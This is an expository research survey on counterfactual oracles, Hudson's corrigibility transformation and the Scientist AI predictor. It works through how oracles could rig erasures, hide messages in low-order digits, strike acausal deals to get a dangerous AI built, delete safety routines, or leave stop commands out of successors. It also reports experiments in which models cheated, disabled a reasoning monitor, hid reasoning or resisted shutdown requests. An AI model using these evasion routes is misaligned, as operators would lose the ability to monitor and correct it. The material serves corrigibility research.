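The agent may also misreport while erasures continue, if its report affects their probability. Operators might test high forecasts more often, so that a report of 0.8 or more has a 2% chance of an erasure and any lower report has a 1% chance. If the agent still believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.01 × 0.49 = 0.0049, while reporting 0.8 earns 0.02 × 0.48 = 0.0096, so it reports 0.8. The seemingly sensible policy of checking surprising answers more often here rewards the agent for giving them.

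The designers could remove the agent's incentive to change q by adding a compensatory term. Whenever people read the answer, the agent would receive the reward it would have expected after an erasure, m². Its expected total would then be q × m² + (1 − q) × m² = m², regardless of q. But m is the agent's own estimate, so the reward is now a pseudo-utility, and the agent can raise it by modifying its estimator. If it makes itself certain that the company will survive, it receives 1 instead of 0.49 whenever people read its answer. After an erasure, its report of 1 earns only 0.4 on average. With q at 1%, the expected total is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.994, about twice what it expects with an unmodified estimator.

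If the designers used the reported number x in place of m, the reward would depend only on facts, because anyone can read x. But the agent would get x² for almost every answer, so it would report 1 and expect the same 0.994 without having to rewire itself.

A fixed reward weakens the agent's incentive to raise q. If the agent gets 0.4 whenever people read its answer, it still does best by reporting m, because the reward is the same for every report. Raising q from 1% to 2% now gains it only 0.01 × (0.49 − 0.4) = 0.0009. To reduce the gain to zero, the designers would have to set the reward at 0.49, which they can't do without knowing the estimate they are asking for. Soares and colleagues found the same difficulty with a fixed reward for shutting down.

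Changing the scoring rule doesn't help either. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's recipe, an honest agent expects g(m) from an erasure. The graph of g always curves upwards, so it can cross zero at most twice. For nearly every value of m, the agent therefore has some reason to cause erasures or to prevent them.

So Armstrong's claim holds if and only if the erasure is unriggable. An unriggable erasure is easier to arrange than an unriggable shutdown button, because no person has to decide when the erasure happens. Armstrong had already recommended a quantum measurement as the random event for utility indifference, and one would work just as well for an erasure, provided the agent can't interfere with the equipment that reads the result and hides the message.

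### Self-improvement

Under the honest-report design, an agent that improves its expectation estimator also improves its score. The oracle that gives the company a 0.7 chance of survival expects a score of 0.49 per erasure. If it became good enough to know the outcome in advance, it would report 1 when the company was going to survive and 0 when it wasn't. By its present estimates, its expected score would then be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If it instead rewired itself to believe 0.9, it would report 0.9, and its expected score by those same estimates would fall to 0.45. An indifferent agent, by contrast, can gain by distorting the estimates used to calculate its compensation.

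Self-improvement and honesty agree only in the worlds with an erasure. If people read the report, the agent gets zero whatever happens next, so it has no reason to preserve a safeguard that matters only if the report is read. Suppose the designers gave the agent a routine that checks each answer for dangerous content. The routine uses computing power, and deleting it would raise the expected score after an erasure from 0.490 to 0.491. An agent that can rewrite itself deletes the routine, however much harm it would have prevented.

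Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues shows that an indifferent agent omits a stop command from its construction machinery for a similar reason. Both agents will sacrifice any amount of safety in the branch they ignore for a tiny gain in the other.

The neglected branch is different in each case, though. For the indifferent agent, it is the world after a button press, in which its successors may still be running machinery. For the oracle, it is nearly every case in which people use it. Two safeguards protect them: the oracle is in a box, and the system switches it off before anyone reads its answer. Designers can't rely on the oracle to maintain these safeguards, or to build successors that would.

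The oracle also has no reason to get better at predicting how people react to its forecasts, because doing so does not affect its score. Its operators would need those predictions to adjust a forecast before publishing it.

### Few lessons, and a judge nobody can watch

An oracle that learns only from erasures learns slowly. If 1% of its answers are erased and it needs 500 scored forecasts to become accurate, people have to ask roughly 50,000 questions. Raising the rate to 10% cuts this to 5,000, but people lose one answer in ten.

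A partial reply is that ordinary machine learning often works under the same restriction. Arbital's article on Christiano's counterfactual oversight recommends training a system continuously on a random subset of the cases it actually handles. If people have to label these cases by hand and the system performs its task often, they can label only a small fraction anyway, so erasures add little to the burden. This reply works best for frequent, similar tasks and is less helpful for a question that comes up once, such as whether a new kind of weapon will start a war.

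Every question also needs an answer that an automatic judge can score. *Contest* gives an example of how to meet this requirement when people are deciding which team to fund. They commit to choosing two teams at random if there is an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle to predict which team would most consistently outperform the others. An oracle that can name any plan tends to favour plans that people are likely to carry out. The random choice avoids this because every team has the same chance of being funded, so only its quality matters. The drawback is that people have to fund two randomly chosen teams after each erasure.

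Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the judge. Critics of the design asked in an online discussion how anyone could build a judge secure against a superintelligence. People can't supervise the judge by reading the erased answers, because the oracle has to be sure that nobody will read them.

Under the scoring formula, even a small chance that somebody sees an erased answer could give the oracle a reason to hide a message in it. A report loses only the square of its difference from the true estimate, so an oracle that hides a message in the digits after the sixth decimal place loses less than 10⁻¹² per erasure. If there is one chance in a thousand that somebody sees the erased answer, and the message would persuade this person to keep the company alive, an oracle that reported about 0.7 would score about 0.91 in that case instead of an expected 0.49. The message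 would therefore raise its expected score by about 0.0004 per erasure, hundreds of millions of times the penalty. Rounding answers to two decimal places would remove most of the room for such messages, but it would also rule out the long answers that make this oracle more useful than one limited to a short list.

### More than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a question to a second oracle after losing the first oracle's answer to an erasure. The first oracle is rewarded only in worlds with an erasure, and if it expects people to read the second oracle's answer in those worlds, it has to take the effects of that answer into account.

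Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast, and people respond to each erasure by asking a fresh oracle of the same kind until a forecast is published. Each oracle then earns a reward only if another oracle's forecast is published instead of its own. If all the oracles reason alike, they report 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the erasures were supposed to prevent, however rare or common erasures are.

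The oracles can belong to different owners. If several firms forecast the same market and each randomly decides whether to erase its own forecast, independently of the others, the other firms' forecasts are still public when one firm's is erased. Each oracle then learns from a world that the others have influenced.

Oracles may also help one another deliberately. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong argues that two counterfactual oracles are enough to defeat the design, even if they can't communicate. Each hides the design of a dangerous AI in its message, and that AI would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. The hidden text could go in the least significant part of the answer, where it would lose the oracle almost no reward. Each oracle helps the other in worlds where it can't earn any reward itself, and in return gets help in the worlds where it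 can.

The quadratic score shows roughly how much an oracle gains from the deal. Suppose each oracle has an independent 1% chance of an erasure and would expect 0.49 per erasure from an honest report. Suppose also, pessimistically, that anyone who reads the hidden design builds the AI, which then makes a report of 1 come true. When one oracle has an erasure, people read the other's message 99% of the time. An oracle that takes part in the deal and reports almost exactly 1 therefore expects about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.994 per erasure. In about 98% of cases, people read both messages and neither oracle earns anything, but the AI still gets built.

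The oracles can coordinate without communicating if each expects the other to reason as it does. An oracle that concludes "we should both include the design" can predict that the other will conclude the same. Armstrong notes that they won't necessarily coordinate. Whether they do depends on how they make decisions, their incentives and the precautions people take.

One precaution would be to build an oracle that considers only what its own message causes. Such an oracle would leave out the design, because including it helps only the other oracle. But Armstrong later pointed out that the other oracle could commit in advance to including a design for an AI that rewards only oracles that did the same. Including the design would then cause the first oracle to get a higher reward.

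Armstrong therefore suggested a mixed rule. The oracle predicts what the others would do if it gave a fixed default answer, then chooses its own answer as if their behaviour couldn't change. A partner that cooperates only with oracles that cooperate wouldn't cooperate in response to the default answer, so the oracle sees nothing to gain from cooperating and no deal is made. The rule can still fail against a partner that is bound to include its design whatever the oracle does, or that convincingly pretends to be. Armstrong also expects an agent with this rule to build successors without it, because an agent that refuses every deal does worse than one that accepts good ones.

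A commenter on the original post argued that the failure can happen without a deal. Suppose one oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself, and both forecasts happen to encode the same AI. In the share-price oracle's simulation, people read the crop forecast and build the AI, which then manipulates the stock market so that share prices encode its code. This makes the share-price forecast correct. The crop forecast is correct in the same way, and neither oracle has tried to achieve anything.

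The commenter suggested that each oracle should imagine a world in which its own program, and every other program with the same logical structure, outputs nothing. This would be like running a perfect simulation of the world and changing the millionth digit of pi to 7 whenever anything in the simulation computes it, so that even the maths books in that world give the digit as 7. The commenter conceded that it might be hard to define formally what counts as a computation, and nobody can build the repair without that definition.

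Operators who control all the oracles can more simply use a single random draw for all of them. An erasure then applies to every oracle at once, so no oracle's message can influence the worlds in which another is rewarded. This removes both the accidental influence and the motive for a deal. However, if an oracle forecasts a share price three months ahead, an erasure would leave every oracle unread until the price was known. A shared draw also doesn't cover oracles that other people run, some of which Armstrong assumes will be less secure.

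### Forecasts for people who read them

Even a secure counterfactual oracle with no rivals forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig illustrates the problem with a model of a start-up whose chance of success depends on the forecast its founder hears. Without a forecast, the chance is 0.4, so the oracle would report 0.4. But a founder who reads that number has only about a 0.31 chance of success. A forecast of 0.31 lowers the chance to about 0.23, and repeated corrections bring the forecast down to 0.1, where it matches the founder's actual chance. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 would also be accurate if the founder read them.

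In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the Scientist AI's predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and designers never adjust it according to the effects of its answers. If they record what happened after a forecast, the record can go into the data for a future predictor. The system therefore needs no erasures, and it can learn from everything in its data instead of from one case in a hundred.

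When the answer to a question can affect the outcome, the predictor estimates what would happen if the system released each possible number. Separate code, called the scaffold, then looks for a number that would still be right after its release. If there are several, it chooses between them by rules the designers have written down and audited, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The scaffold withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) by more than a set amount. An increase in risk from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7, while an increase from 10% to 11% raises them by about 0.1.

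Heitzig proposes his set-valued answers as a rule for the scaffold's choice. But his start-up example shows that removing the choice doesn't answer people's question. The smallest set that meets his conditions contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because a founder who starts from 0.4 drifts downwards and never reaches the better outcomes. A more even-handed version includes every self-confirming forecast, but the resulting range, from 0.1 to 0.9, tells the founder very little. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

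He also leaves open how a predictor can learn how people would react to reports that are never issued, since only the issued report leads to an outcome. The counterfactual oracle has an advantage here because it forecasts what happens if its report is erased, and each occasional erasure shows whether the forecast was right.

Removing the erasure also removes the guarantee that came with it. Nothing in the Scientist AI's training rewards manipulation, but training might still produce a predictor that manipulates people by accident. The paper's main theorem says that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

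C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous before training and training could multiply this share by at most a thousand, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure the real ones. It argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because training contains no signal that points towards harm. The theorem requires only that a finite C exists. The argument for a small R doesn't cover harm that a single wrong answer could cause.

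The paper tries to define "no signal" precisely using a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given everything known before deployment, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. In a simple example, a marker moves one step left or right each turn, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker to a point 5 steps to the right of wherever it is, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards the mirror-image point on the left. But it could steer the marker towards the centre, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out some hidden goals and permits others. The paper adds that the symmetry is hard to test by looking at a predictor's answers.

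Their guarantee covers a single predictor. They leave to future work whether it still holds when several interact, the case that caused problems for Armstrong's oracles. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) deliberately makes several predictors compete, so that one can gain only at another's expense. So far, the evidence that this produces honest forecasts comes only from a toy environment.

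## A corrigible goal built from a prediction

Rubi Hudson, who wrote *Joint Scoring Rules*, also wrote *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026, first released in October 2025), which builds a corrigible goal from predictions. The method starts from almost any goal and rewards the agent for what it predicts each action would achieve if it could refuse shutdowns and other updates without penalty. Like an indifferent agent, the transformed agent plans as if nobody will shut it down. But because its reward is a prediction, it also needs a predictor with no incentive to misreport, which is what the designers of oracles were looking for.

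### Four changes to the goal

In Hudson's example, an agent on a small grid tries to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may send a shutdown signal, and a button off the route disables the signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the target directly earns a reward of 10, the signal comes half the time, and the detour to the button reduces the reward by 2. An agent that has to obey the signal has an expected reward of 5 from the direct route and 8 from the detour, so it disables the signal. If the designers instead give it a reward of 20 for shutting down, it has a reason to keep stepping on the tile until the signal comes.

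The transformation changes the goal in four steps:

1. Make the goal myopic, so that the agent cares only about the reward for its current action. That reward is the total the agent predicts it would go on to earn under its original goal. This alone doesn't change what the agent does, because it still predicts 8 from the detour and 5 from the direct route.
2. Let the agent refuse updates for free. With every action, it also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives. Going direct and refusing is worth 10, so the agent no longer has a reason to spend 2 on the detour.
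3. Score every action as if the agent had refused. Going direct now earns 10 whether the agent accepts or refuses.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

If Q(a, refuse) is the total the agent predicts from taking action a and refusing updates, the new reward is

R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse),
R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ.

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes direct and refuses | 10 | 10 |
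| Goes direct and accepts | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Takes the detour and refuses | 8 | 8 |
| Takes the detour and accepts | 8 | 8 + δ |

The transformed agent takes the direct route and shuts down if the signal comes. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, even if none arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. The bonus is the same for both routes, so it doesn't affect which one the agent takes.

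Accepting always earns exactly δ more than refusing, even if the prediction is badly wrong. With Armstrong's compensatory term, by contrast, an error in either of its two estimates gives the agent a reason to cause or prevent the change. A wrong prediction can still make the transformed agent go to the button. If the agent predicts that the direct route is worth only 7, it takes the detour for 8.

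The agent must actually be able to refuse to shut down. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson's forum post about the method, contrasts this with asking for a prediction that assumes no shutdown happens. If someone presses a button that reliably forces a shutdown, the agent keeps running only in a tiny set of very strange worlds, such as ones where it is in a simulation, and its predictions for those worlds would be nearly worthless. An agent that can refuse only has to predict what would happen if it refused.

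This also stops the coin trick. An agent that refuses the shutdown after tails still gets 0, so it gains nothing by building an arm to press its button.

The drawback is that designers give the agent a veto over its own shutdown. The post describes replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. An agent that learned the original goal in training instead of the transformed one would use the veto every time.

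### What the agent gains and loses

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels never took effect. Designers choose the channels, which might include a button or a code phrase. The agent may still resist updates from other sources, such as a stranger who tries to reprogram it.

Theorem 3.1 applies to any "basic" goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. It states that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first update request, the transformed agent serves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly. The second result assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal motivates it. Hudson expects any exceptions to favour the transformed agent, because people may cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction.

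The agent ranks its actions by Q(a, refuse), plus δ if it accepts. The prediction already assumes that the agent refuses updates, so the ranking would not change if updates stopped working, which proves that the agent is corrigible. No other corrigible goal can serve the original goal better, if we assume when comparing them that the agent keeps its goal through every designated update.

The performance guarantee covers only the time before a request. The transformed agent makes the same bad bets about its own shutdown as Soares and colleagues' agent, because it predicts outcomes as if it will refuse an update, but then accepts the update. Hudson criticises Thornley's proposal for treating a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, but the transformed agent also plans as if it were sure to survive.

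The agent has no reason to protect its button either. In a footnote, Hudson acknowledges that the method does not discourage actions that prevent updates if they have no downside for the agent, so designers must make sure that interfering with the channels always has one. Even that may not be enough if interfering also brings a benefit. Carey describes a machine that could reuse its button's parts. If the parts made the detour worth 10.1, the transformed agent would take it, because 10.1 + δ is more than 10 + δ. Hudson accepts that an agent may disable its shutdown as a side effect of other work, and suggests a separate incentive to act cautiously.

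Designers may also want to stop an agent halfway through an action. Hudson calls a goal interruptible if it is corrigible and the possibility of interruption never changes which actions are best. The transformed goal has this property. Suppose a robot gets 10 points when it puts a box on a shelf. If someone might stop it on the way, it has a reason to wait until nobody is around. If it gets its points for the prediction it makes before it sets off, an interruption doesn't reduce them.

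Theorem 3.5 states that every interruptible goal must work this way, with a reward that depends on the situation and the chosen action but not on the results. The theorem assumes a wide enough choice of actions, meaning that for each action there is another that is more likely to cause an update than to make any other difference.

### Rewriting itself and building successors

The agent's own predictor calculates the reward, which makes the reward a pseudo-utility. An agent may be able to raise a pseudo-utility by modifying its estimator. The transformation avoids this by giving the agent the reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out.

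Suppose the agent on the grid could spend one step rewiring its predictor so that every later prediction came out as 100. The predictor hasn't been rewired yet when the agent chooses, so it accounts for the lost step and predicts 9 under the original goal. Rewiring gives a reward of 9 + δ, compared with 10 + δ for walking on. The inflated rewards would come in later steps, which a myopic agent doesn't care about. An agent that wasn't myopic would rewire itself to get them. Even a myopic agent could get an inflated reward at once if the designers gave the reward after the action.

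Theorem 4.1 extends this to an agent that has learned a slightly wrong goal, perhaps because it values the reward signal itself. Such an agent has no reason to change its goal to get a higher reward, as long as it is myopic and its mistaken goal matches the intended one in every situation where the agent keeps that goal. The theorem again assumes that an action's effects don't depend on the agent's goal.

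The predictions could still come from a faulty version of the original, long-term goal, one that does favour tampering. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* raises this objection and argues that training would weed out some of these faults, especially if designers switched between several corrigible goals. The theorem doesn't support this hope about training.

The formulas also seem to allow another kind of rewrite. The prediction assumes that the agent will go on pursuing its original goal, so the agent loses nothing by deleting the transformation and pursuing that goal. If the deletion frees memory worth 0.1, the agent gets 10.1 + δ by deleting the transformation, so it does. Theorem 4.1 doesn't exclude this, because the agent gains from the extra memory and not from having a different goal.

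Myopia also depends on the agent considering only what its choice causes, an approach known as causal decision theory. If the agent instead reasons that its earlier and later selves choose as it does, it might rewire the predictor for its next self, expecting its previous self to have done the same for it. This would be like the deal between Armstrong's oracles, except that the partners are the same agent at different times.

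Hudson calls this dependence one of the method's two biggest theoretical limitations. A reader of Hudson's post objected that language models can adopt other decision theories. Hudson replied that training would probably select against those theories and that designers could also train against them directly, but worried that this might not be robust.

The other limitation is that the agent may build successors that can't be stopped. In the construction example of Soares and colleagues, machinery without a stop command is worth 10 under the original goal and machinery with one is worth 9. The basic transformation keeps this order, so the agent leaves out the command.

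Hudson therefore extends the method in two ways. The agent can refuse updates to any agent it creates, and to any agents those create, so a successor that accepts updates no longer puts the original goal at risk. The designers also subtract a penalty from every action that creates an agent without the same kind of corrigible goal. The penalty must be larger than the gap between the best and worst predictions. If predictions range from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 lowers the value of building the machinery without a stop command from 10 to −1, below that of any permitted action.

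Theorem 3.6 states that the extended goal is corrigible and gives the agent no reason to create a successor that isn't corrigible. The theorem also states that the agent loses no performance before an update request, but the baseline is an agent already subject to the penalty. The comparison therefore leaves out the performance lost by adding stop commands.

This proof assumes a known list of the actions that create unsafe agents, because the penalty can't apply to an unidentified action. Hudson suggests that, in the short term, the list could cover training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would miss the construction machinery and probably the deletion that frees memory. Soares and colleagues rejected penalties because of gaps like these.

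Hudson doubts that anyone will find a complete definition of creating an agent, but hopes an agent can learn the category from examples. A category that is too broad would be safer than one that is too narrow, since the agent would lose only some useful actions.

### Making two predictors compete

In practice, a neural network makes the predictions. Many learning agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Hudson uses the critic's estimates as the reward. If the actor and critic share most of one network, they have the same information, so one can reasonably treat the critic's estimates as the agent's beliefs.

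Designers can check these estimates only if the agent sometimes refuses an update. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so the critic can learn about both from either. But the critic needs some real refusals to learn what follows a refused update. These refusals serve the same purpose as erasures for Armstrong's oracle, and they have a similar drawback, because people must sometimes let the agent ignore their updates.

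*Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* conjectures that the rate of refusals could fall towards zero during training. It also suggests making each decision to refuse independent of the others, so that people can repeat an important request. An agent that refuses 1% of requests would then refuse the same request twice in a row only once in 10,000 times.

A critic rewarded for accuracy may also slant its predictions to influence which action the agent takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* explains this with an example in which one action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. For instance, the actions could be funding one of two projects, with a company choosing the more promising one. The critic's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which is a proper scoring rule.

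If the predictor reports honestly, the company funds the first project, and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it reports that the first project has only a 0.2 chance of success, the company funds the second, and an honest report on that project has an expected score of −0.56. The false report about the first project leads to a better score because the second project usually fails, which makes its result easier to predict.

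Hudson's remedy uses two predictors and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. For each project, the company believes the more optimistic forecast. The table shows each predictor's expected reward.

| Forecasts | Company funds | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | First project | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first understates the first project, at 0.2 | First project | −0.22 | +0.22 |
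| Both understate the first project, at 0.2 | Second project | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first overstates the second project, at 0.9 | Second project | −1.19 | +1.19 |

The predictors have no reason to tell the same lie, because each could gain 0.22 by switching to the truth. Neither gains from steering the company towards a predictable project, since that raises both scores equally. A set of forecasts is an equilibrium if no predictor can do better by changing its own. Hudson proves that, with two or more predictors, every equilibrium leads to the best action and an honest forecast for it. Only zero-sum scoring rules like this one can do this without favouring particular outcomes, so the incentive is very unlikely to arise by accident.

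The two scores always add up to zero, so if these predictors care only about their scores, they could not both gain from a deal like the one between Armstrong's oracles. The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Hudson relaxed this assumption in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, randomly switching off parts of a model to get two slightly different predictions.

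The competition still worked. Models trained without it became better at predicting the outcome of whichever action the user chose, because they steered the user towards actions with predictable outcomes, but their forecasts across all the actions got worse. With competition, accuracy improved on both measures and the user's choices kept getting better. Hudson proposes using this competition for the critic in the corrigibility transformation, but doesn't test the combination.

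### Tests on grids and language models

Hudson tested the transformation on two small grids. On the first, an agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. Each tile could be disabled with its own button, and only one tile was a designated channel. The agent was supposed to disable the other tile but accept shutdown from the designated one.

In the two set-ups where the designated tile was active, the transformed agent accepted the shutdown in 89% and 92% of training runs. This is about as often as possible, since the signal came only 90% of the time. Four other designs accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. One of these could not refuse a shutdown, and it took the detour that the theory predicts, disabling the designated tile in 62.5% of runs in one set-up and about 80% in the other.

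Another of the four got 128 points for shutting down and 32 for reaching the target, yet it accepted shutdown only 9% of the time. Accepting would clearly have earned it more, so it had not learned to do what its reward favoured. Its failure is better evidence of how hard the reward was to learn from than of the incentives the reward created. The transformed agent's reward was easier to learn from because the agent received its bonus with every action that accepted updates, whether or not a signal came.

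On the second grid, the agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test environments, depending on how much fruit there was. An agent that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit.

An agent given a large reward for being updated did almost as well when fruit was plentiful, at 96%, but the rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. It would also ignore ripe fruit beside it to look for supervised fruit that would trigger an update.

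In the third experiment, the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo each attempted 64 programming tasks whose tests were impossible to pass honestly. The models were told to cheat. They were also told that another model was monitoring their reasoning and would stop their code from running if it detected an intention to cheat, and that hiding their reasoning could help. In two of the three versions of the experiment, they could also disable the monitor.

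| Average over three models | Told to pass the tests | Same, and able to disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | Not possible | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformation is meant to make an agent accept correction without changing what it is trying to do, so the models should have kept cheating under the transformed goal, and they did. The monitor caught almost every case of cheating in all three versions. The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Given the chance, GLM-5-Turbo always disabled the monitor, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in about a third of tasks and often refused to take part. Kimi-K2.5 made nearly all the attempts to hide reasoning.

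This is weak evidence for the theorems, which describe agents that choose the best action under a particular reward. These models received no such reward, made no predictions of what each action would earn, and had no bonus for accepting updates. Hudson gave them the transformed goal as a plain instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The rate then fell to 1%, which mainly shows that the models follow instructions. The experiment didn't include a version that only told them to leave the monitor alone, so we can't tell whether the rest of the wording mattered.

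The fall in hidden reasoning is more interesting because nobody told the models to be open. A model that acts as though the monitor will be off has no need to hide its reasoning from it. But the first two versions also told the models not to get caught, and dropping that instruction from the third could explain the fall by itself. Hudson expects a model to learn the goal more robustly if designers apply the transformation during training, but leaves that test to future work.

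### Whether current models have a utility function to replace

Current models usually stop when told to, but not always. *ShutdownMod* inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. When the models had no way to check, Qwen's rate on those tasks rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%, so much of what looks like resistance may be doubt about who is asking. Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine, saying they wanted to finish the task. The tests measure only what a model does once a request arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator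 never to make one would still get a perfect score.

It is also unclear whether these models have anything like the utility function that Armstrong's construction modifies. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The functions predicted 94% of choices left out of the fitting. But when the researchers promised a model a high-ranked outcome in return for good writing, judges preferred the result to work done for a low-ranked outcome only 51% of the time. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 77% of the time. The models had consistent preferences, but these didn't seem to motivate their work.

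Models look less consistent in other tests. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it when its attractive feature becomes stronger. They made seven versions of each outcome, from weakest to strongest, and compared each with a fixed alternative. GPT-5.4 chose the stronger versions at least as often as the weaker ones in only 41% of these series, or 59% when it could reason first. The test is strict, since one small dip makes a whole series fail. However, a smaller version of the same model did better, so consistency doesn't simply grow with size.

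Hudson's method changes the reward that designers use in training, so it doesn't depend on finding a utility function inside a trained model. Hudson argues that the changed reward would encourage a model to accept updates even if it has no coherent goal, since accepting an update always earns more reward than taking the same action and refusing the update.
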